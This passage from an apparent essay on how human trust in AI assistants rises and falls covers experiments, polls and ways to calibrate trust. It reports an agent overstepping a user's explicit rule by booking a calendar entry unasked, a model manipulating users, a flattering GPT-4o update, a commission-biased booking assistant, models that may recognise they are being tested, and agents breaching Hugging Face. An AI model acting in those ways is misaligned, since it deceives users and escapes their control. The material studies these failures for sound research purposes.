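Evidence from language models is consistent with the idea that doubts about a system's aims spread to judgments of its ability. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) compared a control group of 250 people with 238 who had an interface that exposed a model's manipulative tactics. On a seven-point scale, the group with the interface rated the model 1.8 points lower for being ethical and 1.5 lower for good intentions. They also rated it one point lower for capability and 1.2 lower for the accuracy of its advice, and their intention to rely on it was one point lower. A model can manipulate people with accurate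 facts, so the lower accuracy ratings may come from doubts about its aims. The interface may also have helped people notice real faults in the advice. The study had no group that learned only that the model was incompetent, so it doesn't show whether doubts about ability spread to intentions in the same way.

### Whether higher trust means a steeper fall

People who trusted a system most may be the most disappointed when it misbehaves, but the comparisons of machines and humans that Kox and colleagues review don't establish this. In some earlier studies, trust fell further after a violation by a machine-like agent than by a human-like one, possibly because people had expected machines to be perfect. But Kox and colleagues also cite studies in which people initially expected no more of machines than of humans, or even less. Machines and humans also differ in many ways besides initial trust,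 and any of these differences could explain a steeper fall for machines.

Part of the supposed effect may be simple arithmetic. In Bhat and colleagues' formula, average trust is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and a failure adds *f* to *β*. If *T* is the trust before the failure and *n* is *α* + *β*, which grows with experience, one failure lowers trust by

*T* · *f* / (*n* + *f*).

With *n* at 10 and *f* at 2, every user loses a sixth of their trust. A user at 0.90 falls to 0.75 and a user at 0.50 falls to about 0.42, so the more trusting user loses more trust but still trusts the system more. If *n* is 100 instead, a user at 0.90 falls to about 0.88. High trust built on a long record should therefore survive a failure better than equally high trust built on a few pleasant conversations. The formula describes how trust might behave and is not evidence that people follow it.

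There is little evidence that perceived alignment makes trust fall more sharply after a system misbehaves. To test this, researchers would have to give two groups different impressions of the same system's values and then show both groups the same misconduct. No published experiment with a language model appears to have done so.

In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this by varying how an agent behaved before and after a violation. Thirty students and professionals read simulated logs of a week with an AI agent and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, the user had told the agent always to ask before adding a study session to the calendar. It asked on day 2, but on day 4 it added a session without asking. The time was free and the entry was correct.

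On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, and rose by 1.27 when it went back. When the agent behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust was 4.43 at the start and 3.43 at the end, even though participants found its last action appropriate (rated 4.71). This incomplete recovery was sensible, because the participants had reason to think the agent might overstep again. They were reading about someone else's calendar, and people might react more strongly if it were their own, or forgive more because they found the agent useful.

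Oh and colleagues also had language models judge how much users would trust different agents. The models' judgments depended more on how well the agent did the task than on whether it overstepped. A developer who relied on them could miss much of the trust that users lose when an agent oversteps.

### False statements by chatbots

The most common surprise for users of language models is probably a hallucination, a false statement that sounds plausible. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 49 per cent said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20 per cent reported a minor loss and 31 per cent a significant one.

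Only 68 per cent of the people behind these figures said they had caught a chatbot in a falsehood, while 18 per cent said they hadn't and 14 per cent weren't sure. Some seem to have lost trust during the survey itself, when they read its example of a hallucination. One wrote that they now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

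Trust can also stay unchanged for several reasons. Some participants were sceptical from the start and expected errors, so seeing one didn't change their minds. Others may never have noticed an error. Ryser and colleagues point out that misplaced trust can persist when users know little about a subject and nothing in the answer seems odd. Some participants also said they always checked the chatbot's output but relied uncritically on its summaries.

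Ryser and colleagues conclude that users adjust their trust to the context rather than becoming generally distrustful. Participants' answers partly support this, but they mix trust with reliance. One participant trusted the chatbot "100%" when a mistake wouldn't matter and 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Since higher stakes don't change the chance that an answer is right, this user seems to have sensibly raised the threshold for using an answer without checking.

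Unexpected misbehavior can leave a user's trust too high or too low. For example, an academic's email assistant might refuse a request from a student with an emergency. If the academic dismisses the refusal as a glitch and changes nothing, the assistant will go on mishandling unusual emails. If the academic concludes that the assistant has no sense of what matters and takes back all the email, the academic loses the benefit of delegating routine mail. Correcting only that one email may also make the academic feel the problem is solved, when the assistant would still refuse the next student with a different emergency.

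### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

After a violation, a system can try to win back trust through what it says. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples for a robot that has gone to the wrong room. The robot could explain that it mixed up the room numbers, apologize and promise that it won't happen again, or deny the mistake and blame the room information someone gave it.

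Apologies, denials and promises do not reliably repair trust. Kox and colleagues cite studies in which apologies worked better after failures of ability and denials after failures of integrity, and others that found the reverse. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes experiments in which robots that apologised and accepted the blame fared better than those that denied it. Denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. Promises are risky because trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks one than after simpler attempts at repair.

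Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of the four fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023, *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!*). Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When Robots Say No* that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover. But unless something about the robot had changed, a person whose trust fully recovered after three mistakes would have been ignoring its record.

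In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, compensation restored more trust than an apology, a denial, an explanation or silence. This may be because compensation leaves the injured person better off, while the other responses offer words at most.

Less is known about chatbots. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared formulaic, sympathetic and explanatory apologies from language models. Participants generally preferred the explanatory ones, but they disagreed about which kind suited a hallucination, and some found the replies too long. Every reply included an apology, so the study couldn't show whether an apology was better than none.

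An apology can raise users' trust in a system without making the system more trustworthy. Users may also never trust a system again, even after its developer has fixed it. In Kox and colleagues' game, participants rated the robot's ability higher after it blamed its weak sensor, although nobody had replaced the sensor. Some participants seem to have excused the robot because they thought of the sensor as separate from it. If the academic's assistant promises to treat emergencies differently, the promise matters only if it changes what the assistant does in later conversations, for instance because the software saves it as an instruction. The academic could learn more by testing the assistant with a few invented emergencies than by reading its apology.

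The explanations that repair trust best may be the least useful. Webb and colleagues describe a study by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust most, while admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. If users react to language models in the same way, training an assistant on their ratings would reward it for blaming outside circumstances, whatever the real cause.

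### When the system had a good reason

A system may depart from instructions because it has information the user lacks. Webb and colleagues studied this case with 38 people who played a firefighting game alongside a robot. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them, and it declined to come. It told half the players only "I'm busy." The others learned that it had to help someone leave the building first. In both versions the robot was helping someone, out of the player's sight, and it came back after 30 seconds.

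Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game. It fell from 8.1 to 4.3 among those who got the curt message and from 8.0 to 4.7 among those who got the explanation, so giving a reason made little difference at first. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 6.2 with the curt message and 7.9 with the explanation. Webb and colleagues suggest that players reacted emotionally to the refusal and thought about the reason later. The robot's return may also have helped, because it matched what the robot had said.

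A longer questionnaire gives weaker support. Overall trust fell by 6.4 points in the group without an explanation and by 5.8 in the group with one. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are so similar that this is little evidence that the explanation had an effect. "I'm busy" is also rather rude, so a polite refusal without a reason would have been a better comparison. The players had to use the robot for some fires, so the study measured their trust but not whether they would have chosen to rely on it.

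Justifying a decision can help a robot regain trust, even among people who disagree with the decision. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants. A justification, which says what norms or values an action upheld, restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness better than an explanation that said only why it acted. People still blamed the robot for the act but credited it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general.

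This seems to conflict with Kox and colleagues' result, in which the partner explained why it chose the quick route but was still seen as less benevolent. The results may differ because of who bore the consequences of the decision. The firefighting robot left the player waiting in order to help someone in greater need, while the scout's partner put the participant in danger to save time. To test this, researchers would need to vary the reason for the decision and the person harmed separately.

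A good reason is also easy to invent. The players couldn't see the person leaving the building, so a shirking robot could have sent the same message and might have won back as much trust. The message was evidence of good priorities only if a robot with worse priorities would have been unlikely to send it, or if players could check it afterwards.

Even a true and sufficient reason may not restore every kind of trust. Suppose the academic had told the assistant never to grant an extension, and it had granted this one because of the emergency. The academic might be delighted with the decision and trust the assistant's judgement more. But the academic would also have learned that the assistant will break an explicit rule it thinks is wrong, and so would have reason to rely less on such rules to limit what it does.

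## Low public trust, rising use and the case against worrying about overtrust

A critic could accept every experiment described so far and still object that overtrust is the wrong thing to worry about. In repeated surveys, most people, at least in the United States, have said they already distrust AI. If they do, the more common mistake may be not using a good system, and warnings about assistants that seem better aligned than they are could lead more people to make it.

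### How much people say they trust AI

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults conducted between 19 and 23 March 2026, gives some initial support to the case against worrying about overtrust. Asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI, 3 per cent said almost all of the time, 18 per cent most of the time, 49 per cent only some of the time and 27 per cent hardly ever. Yet 51 per cent had used AI to research topics they were curious about. That use had risen by 14 points from 37 per cent in April 2025, while trust had hardly changed since then, when 22 per cent trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

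This need not be a contradiction, although Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called it a striking one. At least 30 per cent of adults must have used AI for research without trusting it most of the time, which is sensible if they treat its answers as leads to follow up. The poll doesn't show how many do.

The level of trust that surveys report also depends heavily on how the question is worded. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about information from AI for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and so did AP-NORC, its joint centre with the Associated Press, for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026).

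| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Most trusting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 adults | How much of the time can you trust it? | 21% most or almost all of the time |
| NORC | 7–9 November 2025, 1,090 adults | In general, how much do you trust it? | 5% a lot, 45% some |
| AP-NORC | 29 July–10 August 2026, 1,036 adults | How confident are you that it is reliable and factual? | 9% extremely or very |

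A journalist could therefore report that 9, 21 or 50 per cent of Americans trust what AI tells them. Much of the difference comes from how people in the middle are counted. Someone with "some trust" may hold the same opinion as someone who trusts AI "only some of the time", but a journalist could count just one of them as trusting AI.

Other polls cover AI's effects. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned and 37 per cent felt both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since, although among adults under 30 it rose from 47 to 55 per cent in the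 last year. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that recruited people at random and finds more negative than positive views in all of them.

People can be concerned about AI without distrusting it, though. In the Pew survey, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. People who expect AI to replace workers presumably think it will be able to do the work.

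Questions about the people behind AI come closer to measuring alignment trust. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI development was led by people or organisations that represented respondents' interests. Five per cent said yes, 47 per cent said no, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, and 46 per cent said they didn't know enough to judge. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 per cent trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) has the newest figure, from November, when 33 per cent had confidence in tech leaders, less than for the other groups in the survey. British opinion looks similar. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

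Many people hold these views without knowing much about the companies. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 65 per cent of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83 per cent with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Public opinion is not negative everywhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites international figures in which 59 per cent thought the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks, up from 55 per cent in 2024.

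### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed opinion

American opinion of AI had worsened before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good overall rose from 31 to 39 per cent. Gallup finished interviewing in May and Pew in June, so the breach cannot have affected any of these results.

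The best comparison across the summer shows little change in the fear of losing control of AI. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes an Ipsos poll of 4,506 adults that ended on 5 October. Among registered voters, 62 per cent said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Opposition to letting AI choose military targets did rise, from 49 to 57 per cent. The comparison is fairly good evidence that the incidents had no large and lasting effect on the fear of losing control, but two polls 14 months apart would miss a rise that had already faded or that another event had cancelled out.

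Navigator Research, which polled at shorter intervals, found in contrast that opinion of AI had improved. In September, 42 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably. In its survey of 1–5 October, the figures were 46 and 45 per cent. In the weeks before the October survey, AI leaders had called for slower development and President Trump had held a summit with technology executives. A monthly poll can't show whether either event changed opinion.

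*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports an October poll of 2,545 adults in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than the 65 per cent who saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Respondents may well have had the Hugging Face breach in mind, but the report gives no earlier figure to show whether concern rose after it.

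Comparing results from different pollsters is not a reliable way to track opinion over time. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans thought so in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives 64 per cent for an AP-NORC poll in October. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that worry fell, because YouGov samples from a panel of volunteers, whereas AP-NORC recruits at random. Roser excluded volunteer panels from his comparison because they can give very biased results.

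To show that the breach changed trust, a pollster would need to have asked the same people the same question shortly before and after it, and compared those who had heard of it with those who hadn't. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because people who follow the news differ from people who don't.

### Distrusting AI while relying on an assistant

The main weakness of the objection is that these polls measure trust in AI or its makers in general, while overtrust concerns a particular system doing a particular task. NORC's question begins with "In general", and the same phrase comes near the start of a question about the heads of major AI companies that Americans were asked in November for YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). The academic with the email assistant could think of chatbots that invent references, tell a pollster that AI can be trusted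 only some of the time, and still let the assistant answer students.

Averages also combine people who use AI with people who don't. In NORC's survey, 80 per cent of those who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 73 per cent of weekly users, 56 per cent of occasional users and 20 per cent of those who never used it. Weighted by group size, these figures put trust among all users at about 68 per cent. Non-users, who are not at risk of relying on AI too much, lower the national figure to 50 per cent.

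NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. They may, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it. The Quinnipiac trend is slight evidence against the idea that use builds trust, because trust stayed flat even though many more people were using AI for research by 2026.

People can also think AI is bad for society and still value what it does for them. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 50 per cent said it was good for them personally, so at least 7 per cent said both. In Navigator's poll, 35 per cent of those who viewed AI unfavourably reported using it.

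A person who thinks AI companies care only about profit may reasonably believe that a chatbot can add up a column of figures. This combination of low alignment trust and high competence trust causes no trouble until the company's interests affect the answer. Customers of the crooked booking assistant could be deeply cynical about the travel industry and still see nothing wrong with the assistant's suggestions. General wariness also doesn't reliably protect people from a persuasive reply. Participants in the flattery experiments trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them about as much.

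### Evidence of unchecked reliance

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the most widely quoted figures on unchecked reliance. It reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, but 66 per cent relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent made mistakes in their work because of AI (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*). About half said they did not understand AI or when and how it was used (Melbourne Business School, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*).

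If the first two figures described the same group, at least 20 per cent of people would rely on AI without checking its output, even though they don't trust it. The overlap could be smaller, because people who use AI at work probably trust it more than average.

The 66 per cent is a share of people, so it doesn't show how often they skipped the check or what was at stake when they did. Some answers, such as a suggested synonym, don't need checking. The 56 per cent isn't compared with the errors people would have made without AI. Both figures are probably too low, because they depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit, and nobody can report a mistake they never noticed.

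Laboratory evidence is better on that last point, because the researchers knew which outputs were wrong. In the planted-error experiment described earlier, most participants overlooked a missing step when the AI reached the majority verdict, even though the researchers asked them whether its reasoning contained an error. Ordinary users get no such prompt, though they may have more to lose than crowdworkers and so may take more care.

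Everyday behaviour also suggests that general suspicion does little to improve people's judgement in particular cases. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 28 per cent of Americans said they had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. Spotting a fake video differs from checking an assistant's work, but both require people to become suspicious at the right moment.

### What undertrust costs

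Refusing a good system can do harm, and the objection is correct on that point. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 14 per cent still wanted to rely solely on the human. If, hypothetically, the human missed 10 tumours in 100 and the AI missed 5, those respondents would be accepting twice the risk of a missed tumour.

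Another 81 per cent wanted both, which Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took as a sign of distrust. That interpretation is less certain, because a doctor and an AI that make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone. They can also do worse if the doctor overrules the AI when it is right. A patient may also want someone who can explain the result and take responsibility for it.

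A year earlier, O'Neill had found similarly low trust in AI-generated information reassuring. The Hill quotes him as seeing "a healthy amount of skepticism" in it. The two remarks are compatible, because low trust is a mistake only if the system deserves more, and none of these polls measured how reliable AI was at the tasks people had in mind.

NORC's figures partly support the worry that distrust is concentrated among people who are already worse off. In its survey, 35 per cent of adults with incomes below $30,000 reported some or a lot of trust, compared with 58 per cent of those with $100,000 or more. The figures were 41 per cent for people with a high-school education or less and 61 per cent for graduates. Poorer people may have good reasons for their doubts, such as having less to gain from AI in their jobs.

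Whether undertrust is worse than overtrust depends on the stakes and on how easily people can check answers. Suppose a correct answer is worth 5 points to the user, the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and checking an answer subtracts 1 point but catches every error. The table gives the average result per question.

| Loss from acting on a wrong answer | Use without checking | Check first | Don't use |
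|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 100 | −5.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

Someone who refuses to use the assistant gives up 4.0 on each low-stakes question, which adds up over hundreds of them. Never checking its answers works best on those questions but leaves the user 9 worse off on each high-stakes question than checking would. A wary person who uses the assistant and checks its high-stakes answers does well on both kinds of question, so low trust and heavy use can be a good combination.

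If checking is harder, and subtracts 5 from the payoff instead of 1, then checking first gives −0.5 and the best choice for a high-stakes question is not to use the assistant. Many people may be in this position, as only 20 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC that it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. Raising everyone's trust in AI would therefore help people who won't use it for harmless tasks, but hurt people who already let it make high-stakes decisions that they can't check.

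## Ways to bring trust into line with alignment

Users need to trust an honest booking assistant more than a crooked one, since simply raising or lowering trust would not suit everyone. Developers and regulators can try to bring this about by changing the evidence that users see or the tests behind it. Users can also limit what an assistant can do, which helps even when their trust is mistaken.

### Cues that a bad system would find hard to produce

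In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) point out that users see only cues to a system's trustworthiness, such as an accuracy figure, a certificate or a tidy design, and often judge these by rules of thumb. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects the system's ability, intentions or way of working, and it leads its intended users to well-calibrated trust. The last condition depends on the audience, so a cue that works for engineers may mislead beginners.

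Researchers can check whether trust is calibrated by changing the system's real quality and seeing whether trust changes with it. This takes considerable resources, so Liao and Sundar offer a simpler check. A cue will probably support calibrated trust if users are able and motivated to examine it carefully, or if it doesn't trigger an unfounded rule of thumb, such as taking numbers as a sign of intelligence.

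One proposal for discouraging deception is for the industry to favour expensive cues, such as thorough documentation, certification and a record of audits. The idea comes from evolutionary theory, in which a signal is reliable if it is too hard to send for those who lack the quality it advertises. Proponents acknowledge that the expense could also squeeze out small companies.

An expensive cue is not enough to safeguard users' trust, because a rich but dishonest developer can pay for it too. Suppose a user thinks a developer is as likely to be honest as dishonest. If 90 per cent of honest developers and 80 per cent of dishonest ones would display the cue, seeing it raises the user's confidence that the developer is honest from 50 to only 53 per cent. If only 10 per cent of dishonest developers could display it, and the honest share stayed the same, confidence would rise to 90 per cent.

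The best cues may therefore be those that put only dishonest developers at a disadvantage. A booking assistant could show the commission on each hotel it suggests, alongside the best similar hotel that pays no commission. A developer whose assistant recommends hotels on merit would lose little by this, but one whose assistant favors hotels that pay commissions would lose bookings, unless the developer falsified the list and risked an auditor finding out.

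### Explanations and displays of integrity

Explanations are among the most common cues. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) describes several ways they might build trust, such as letting users evaluate how a system reaches its decisions. Good explanations suit what the user already knows and answer the user's actual question, which is often why the system chose one option over another. But the paper argues that people may need trust because explanation is difficult.

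Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong answers. Liao and Sundar cite several studies in which technically sound explanations led to overtrust and over-reliance. They suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without thinking about its content. Novices and people working under mental strain seem especially vulnerable.

Suppose an assistant gets 80 answers right out of 100, and adding explanations raises the share users accept from 70 to 85 per cent, for right and wrong answers alike. Users then accept 12 more right answers and three more wrong ones. They are worse off if accepting a wrong answer harms them more than four times as much as accepting a right one helps them.

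In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. On this view, explanations foster trust only if they justify the belief that a system is trustworthy and that belief leads people to monitor it less. They argue that explanations don't do this for a doctor using a diagnostic system, but may do it for the patient, who has to trust the doctor and the system together. The patient can trust the pair partly because the doctor still monitors the system. Similarly, students have more reason to accept an academic's use of an email assistant if the academic reads its explanations sceptically.

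In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations that display integrity help people decide when to trust an AI. Their 160 participants chose one of four calorie counts for each of 15 photographed dishes. An AI assistant then gave its own answer with an explanation. Participants said whether they thought the assistant could do better than they could, and chose which answer to submit. They gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one.

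The assistant was right about 11 of the 15 dishes, but its explanations differed between four groups. One group read plain explanations, and the others read longer ones that began by stressing honesty, transparency or fairness. The honesty explanations emphasised how confident the assistant was, the transparency ones described how it had reached its answer, and the fairness ones disclosed possible bias. One of these, for example, stated that the people who had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry were all Western and included no chefs.

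Mehrotra and colleagues counted trust as appropriate when participants' stated opinion and choice both favoured the party with the better answer. If the two answers were equally good, the opinion and the choice only had to agree. The last column below also includes cases in which participants chose the party with the better answer despite having said that the other party was better.

| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Overtrust | Undertrust | Chose an answer at least as good as the other |
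|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.8% | 5.0% | 12.3% | 74.5% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 71.8% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 6.5% | 15.3% | 71.2% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 77.0% |

Disclosing bias raised appropriate trust by about 13 percentage points, a statistically clear effect. But participants made good choices only 2.5 points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. The disclosures seem mainly to have brought what people said into line with what they did. Overtrust was slightly higher with the disclosures, though not reliably so, and Mehrotra and colleagues note that the improvement came from raising trust rather than lowering it. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that such explanations would keep people from trusting an assistant too much.

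Talk of honesty, by contrast, raised participants' trust but hardly made it more appropriate. On a scale from 0 to 100, with other factors held constant, self-reported trust was about 8 points higher in the honesty group than in the plain group after a wrong answer, and about 3 points higher after a right one. One participant explained that the assistant mostly talked about being honest and seemed to be, "so I trust it". The honest explanations also contained more information about uncertainty, which may have earned some of this trust. But a dishonest developer can just as easily add a sentence about the importance of honesty.

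### Systems that admit uncertainty

An assistant that admits when it is unsure could help users decide which answers to check. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) presents CERTA, a system that encourages this by giving a language model a question and some text to answer it from, and instructing the model to be honest about its certainty. Fuller versions also give the model a score for how similar the question and text are in meaning and, in one version, how similar the answer is to both.

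The test of CERTA used 30 questions about facts, personal preferences, experts' leading opinions and moral choices. Two models answered each question three times, once each with relevant, incomplete and irrelevant text. An ordinary system answered "I don't know" 106 times. The instruction to be honest raised this to 124, and adding the score for the question and text raised it to 149. The paper reports 240 answers per version, but 30 questions with three kinds of text and two models would give 180.

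Some of this caution was appropriate, since no text can settle whether witty jokes are better than slapstick. But even with relevant text, which was supposed to contain a full answer, GPT-4.1 answered 12 of 30 questions confidently, down from 22. The system may have become too cautious as well as more candid.

CERTA's scores measure whether texts are about similar things, not whether they are true, so a misleading hotel brochure would closely match a question about that hotel. The scores also don't show whether an assistant has bad priorities. The assistant that refused the thesis extension had found and applied the academic's rule, so a similarity score might well have been high.

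Di Scala and colleagues did not test CERTA on users, so they have shown that it changes the answers but not yet how it affects trust. Other research suggests that the effect could be mixed. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of ways to manage the risks of AI agents, cites evidence that users trust agents more when they express uncertainty, while Di Scala and colleagues cite a study in which hedging reduced over-reliance. These findings are compatible, but a system that hedged on every answer might gain trust without giving users any way to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

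### Questions that separate good aims from bad ones

Cues about alignment are only as reliable as the facts behind them, and those facts have to come from some kind of test. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a small set of questions that, like a driving test, only an aligned agent would pass. They represent a person's values as a reward function, which gives each situation a numerical score. An agent is exactly aligned if everything it does is optimal by the person's scores. It is approximately aligned if, wherever it starts, its total score falls short of the best possible total by at most a small amount, *ε*.

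The method assumes that the person and the robot score situations by the same features but may weight them differently. Let *w′* be the robot's weights. A question offers two courses of action, A and B, whose feature totals are Φ(A) and Φ(B). If the person prefers A, an aligned robot should too, which means that

*w′* · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0.

Each question rules out some of the weights the robot might have. Many questions rule out the same weights, so the tester can drop the redundant questions and keep the test short.

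In one example, a robot crosses a small island laid out as a grid. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each ordinary square and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to test its alignment. The first asks whether it prefers going to the goal over visiting more ordinary squares, and the second whether it prefers crossing ordinary squares over water. Any robot that meets the assumptions and answers both correctly is aligned on that island.

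The same reasoning shows which emails would be informative to the academic. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for breaking the rule against extensions and *k* times the student's hardship for refusing a request. Hardship is 0.1 for an ordinary excuse and 1 for an emergency. The academic's *k* is 3, so the academic refuses ordinary excuses and makes exceptions for emergencies. An assistant will refuse the ordinary excuse if its *k* is below 10 and grant the emergency request if its *k* is above 1. The academic can therefore check whether the assistant handles both kinds of request as the academic would by asking it about one of each.

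An assistant that passes the test could still get intermediate cases wrong. If its *k* is 1.5, it will refuse a student with a hardship of 0.5, whom the academic would help. The test covers only the kinds of request its designer considered.

Its assumptions are also strong. The robot must always choose what is best by a single reward function, which allows the tester to predict its behaviour elsewhere. If the tester can only watch the robot, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it faces the same situation. Language models fit these assumptions poorly, since relabelling the options can change their answers and some may recognise that they are being tested.

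Brown and colleagues prove that testing a robot in two environments can establish that it is approximately aligned in infinitely many others with the same situations and rewards. But the tester has to be able to construct any environment and see everything the robot would do there, which nobody can do with a commercial assistant.

The method also worked less well with real people. In a driving simulation using a computer-generated "human" with known values, the best tests classified every set of robot weights correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent. If the test is equally accurate for aligned and misaligned robots, a pass multiplies the odds of alignment by about 2.6, which would raise a tester's confidence from 80 to 91 per cent.

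A robotics thesis, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), tests alignment more directly. In simulations, it compares the robot's path with one that a person demonstrated, in places where the robot had not trained, and finds the two close. This method doesn't require anyone to write down the person's values, but the result applies only to places similar to those in the test. For an email assistant, the equivalent would be to have the user answer emails about invented emergencies first, then compare the assistant's replies with the user's.

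### Evidence about developers and from outsiders

Most users can't run such tests, so they need reasons to believe the people who do. Manzini and colleagues propose collecting evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and third-party governance.

At the design level, developers could test an assistant throughout development, monitor it after release and study how people respond to it. Manzini and colleagues say that current evaluations focus on capabilities and neglect harms that arise from how people use a system. Testing an assistant alone can also miss problems that arise when it deals with other assistants. For example, two assistants competing for concert tickets might each try to force the other into a worse deal.

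Good organisational practice includes publishing claims precise enough to disprove, such as that commission never affects the order of search results, rather than a general promise to put users first. Manzini and colleagues also recommend testing teams that are independent of the assistant's developers. But a company can ignore its own testers, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some experts' unease. Signing a set of principles can improve a company's reputation immediately, while breaking them often has few consequences.

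Third-party governance is meant to address that weakness. Auditors, regulators and professional bodies can check whether a company's internal monitoring is genuine, and give users a way to seek redress. Manzini and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected a laboratory test. A regulator relying on the usual test could not have discovered this. Responsibility can also be unclear when one company builds a model and another turns it into an assistant, since each may blame the other for a failure.

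The value of an outside evaluation depends on what the evaluators can see. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach, for example, had only six days at OpenAI, after the breach had happened. Evaluators embedded in a company during training could see problems earlier and examine evidence that users never get. They would also depend more on the company's cooperation. Users would need to know who pays the evaluators, what they may publish, and whether they can delay a release or only advise against it.

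Manzini and colleagues argue that good evidence reduces the need for trust but can't eliminate it, because some uncertainty about such complex systems will always remain. Outside evaluation also moves some of the trust from the developer to the evaluator, which is an improvement if the evaluator has less to gain from a favourable result.

### Handing over power by stages

Users can limit the damage from misplaced trust by giving an assistant authority gradually. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* describes data-analysis agents that prepare dashboards but wait for an expert's review before publishing them, and tutoring agents that may revise lesson plans but not grading criteria. Manzini and colleagues suggest pausing agents regularly so that users can review and authorise their actions, or banning certain actions completely. People seem to make a similar distinction on their own, since participants in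 an earlier experiment were much less willing to let an adviser act than to consult it. But there appears to be little experimental evidence on whether granting authority in stages makes trust better calibrated.

The academic might first let the assistant draft replies, then let it make changes that are easy to undo, such as moving meetings, and later let it send routine replies. The assistant would still need approval for unfamiliar or high-stakes decisions.

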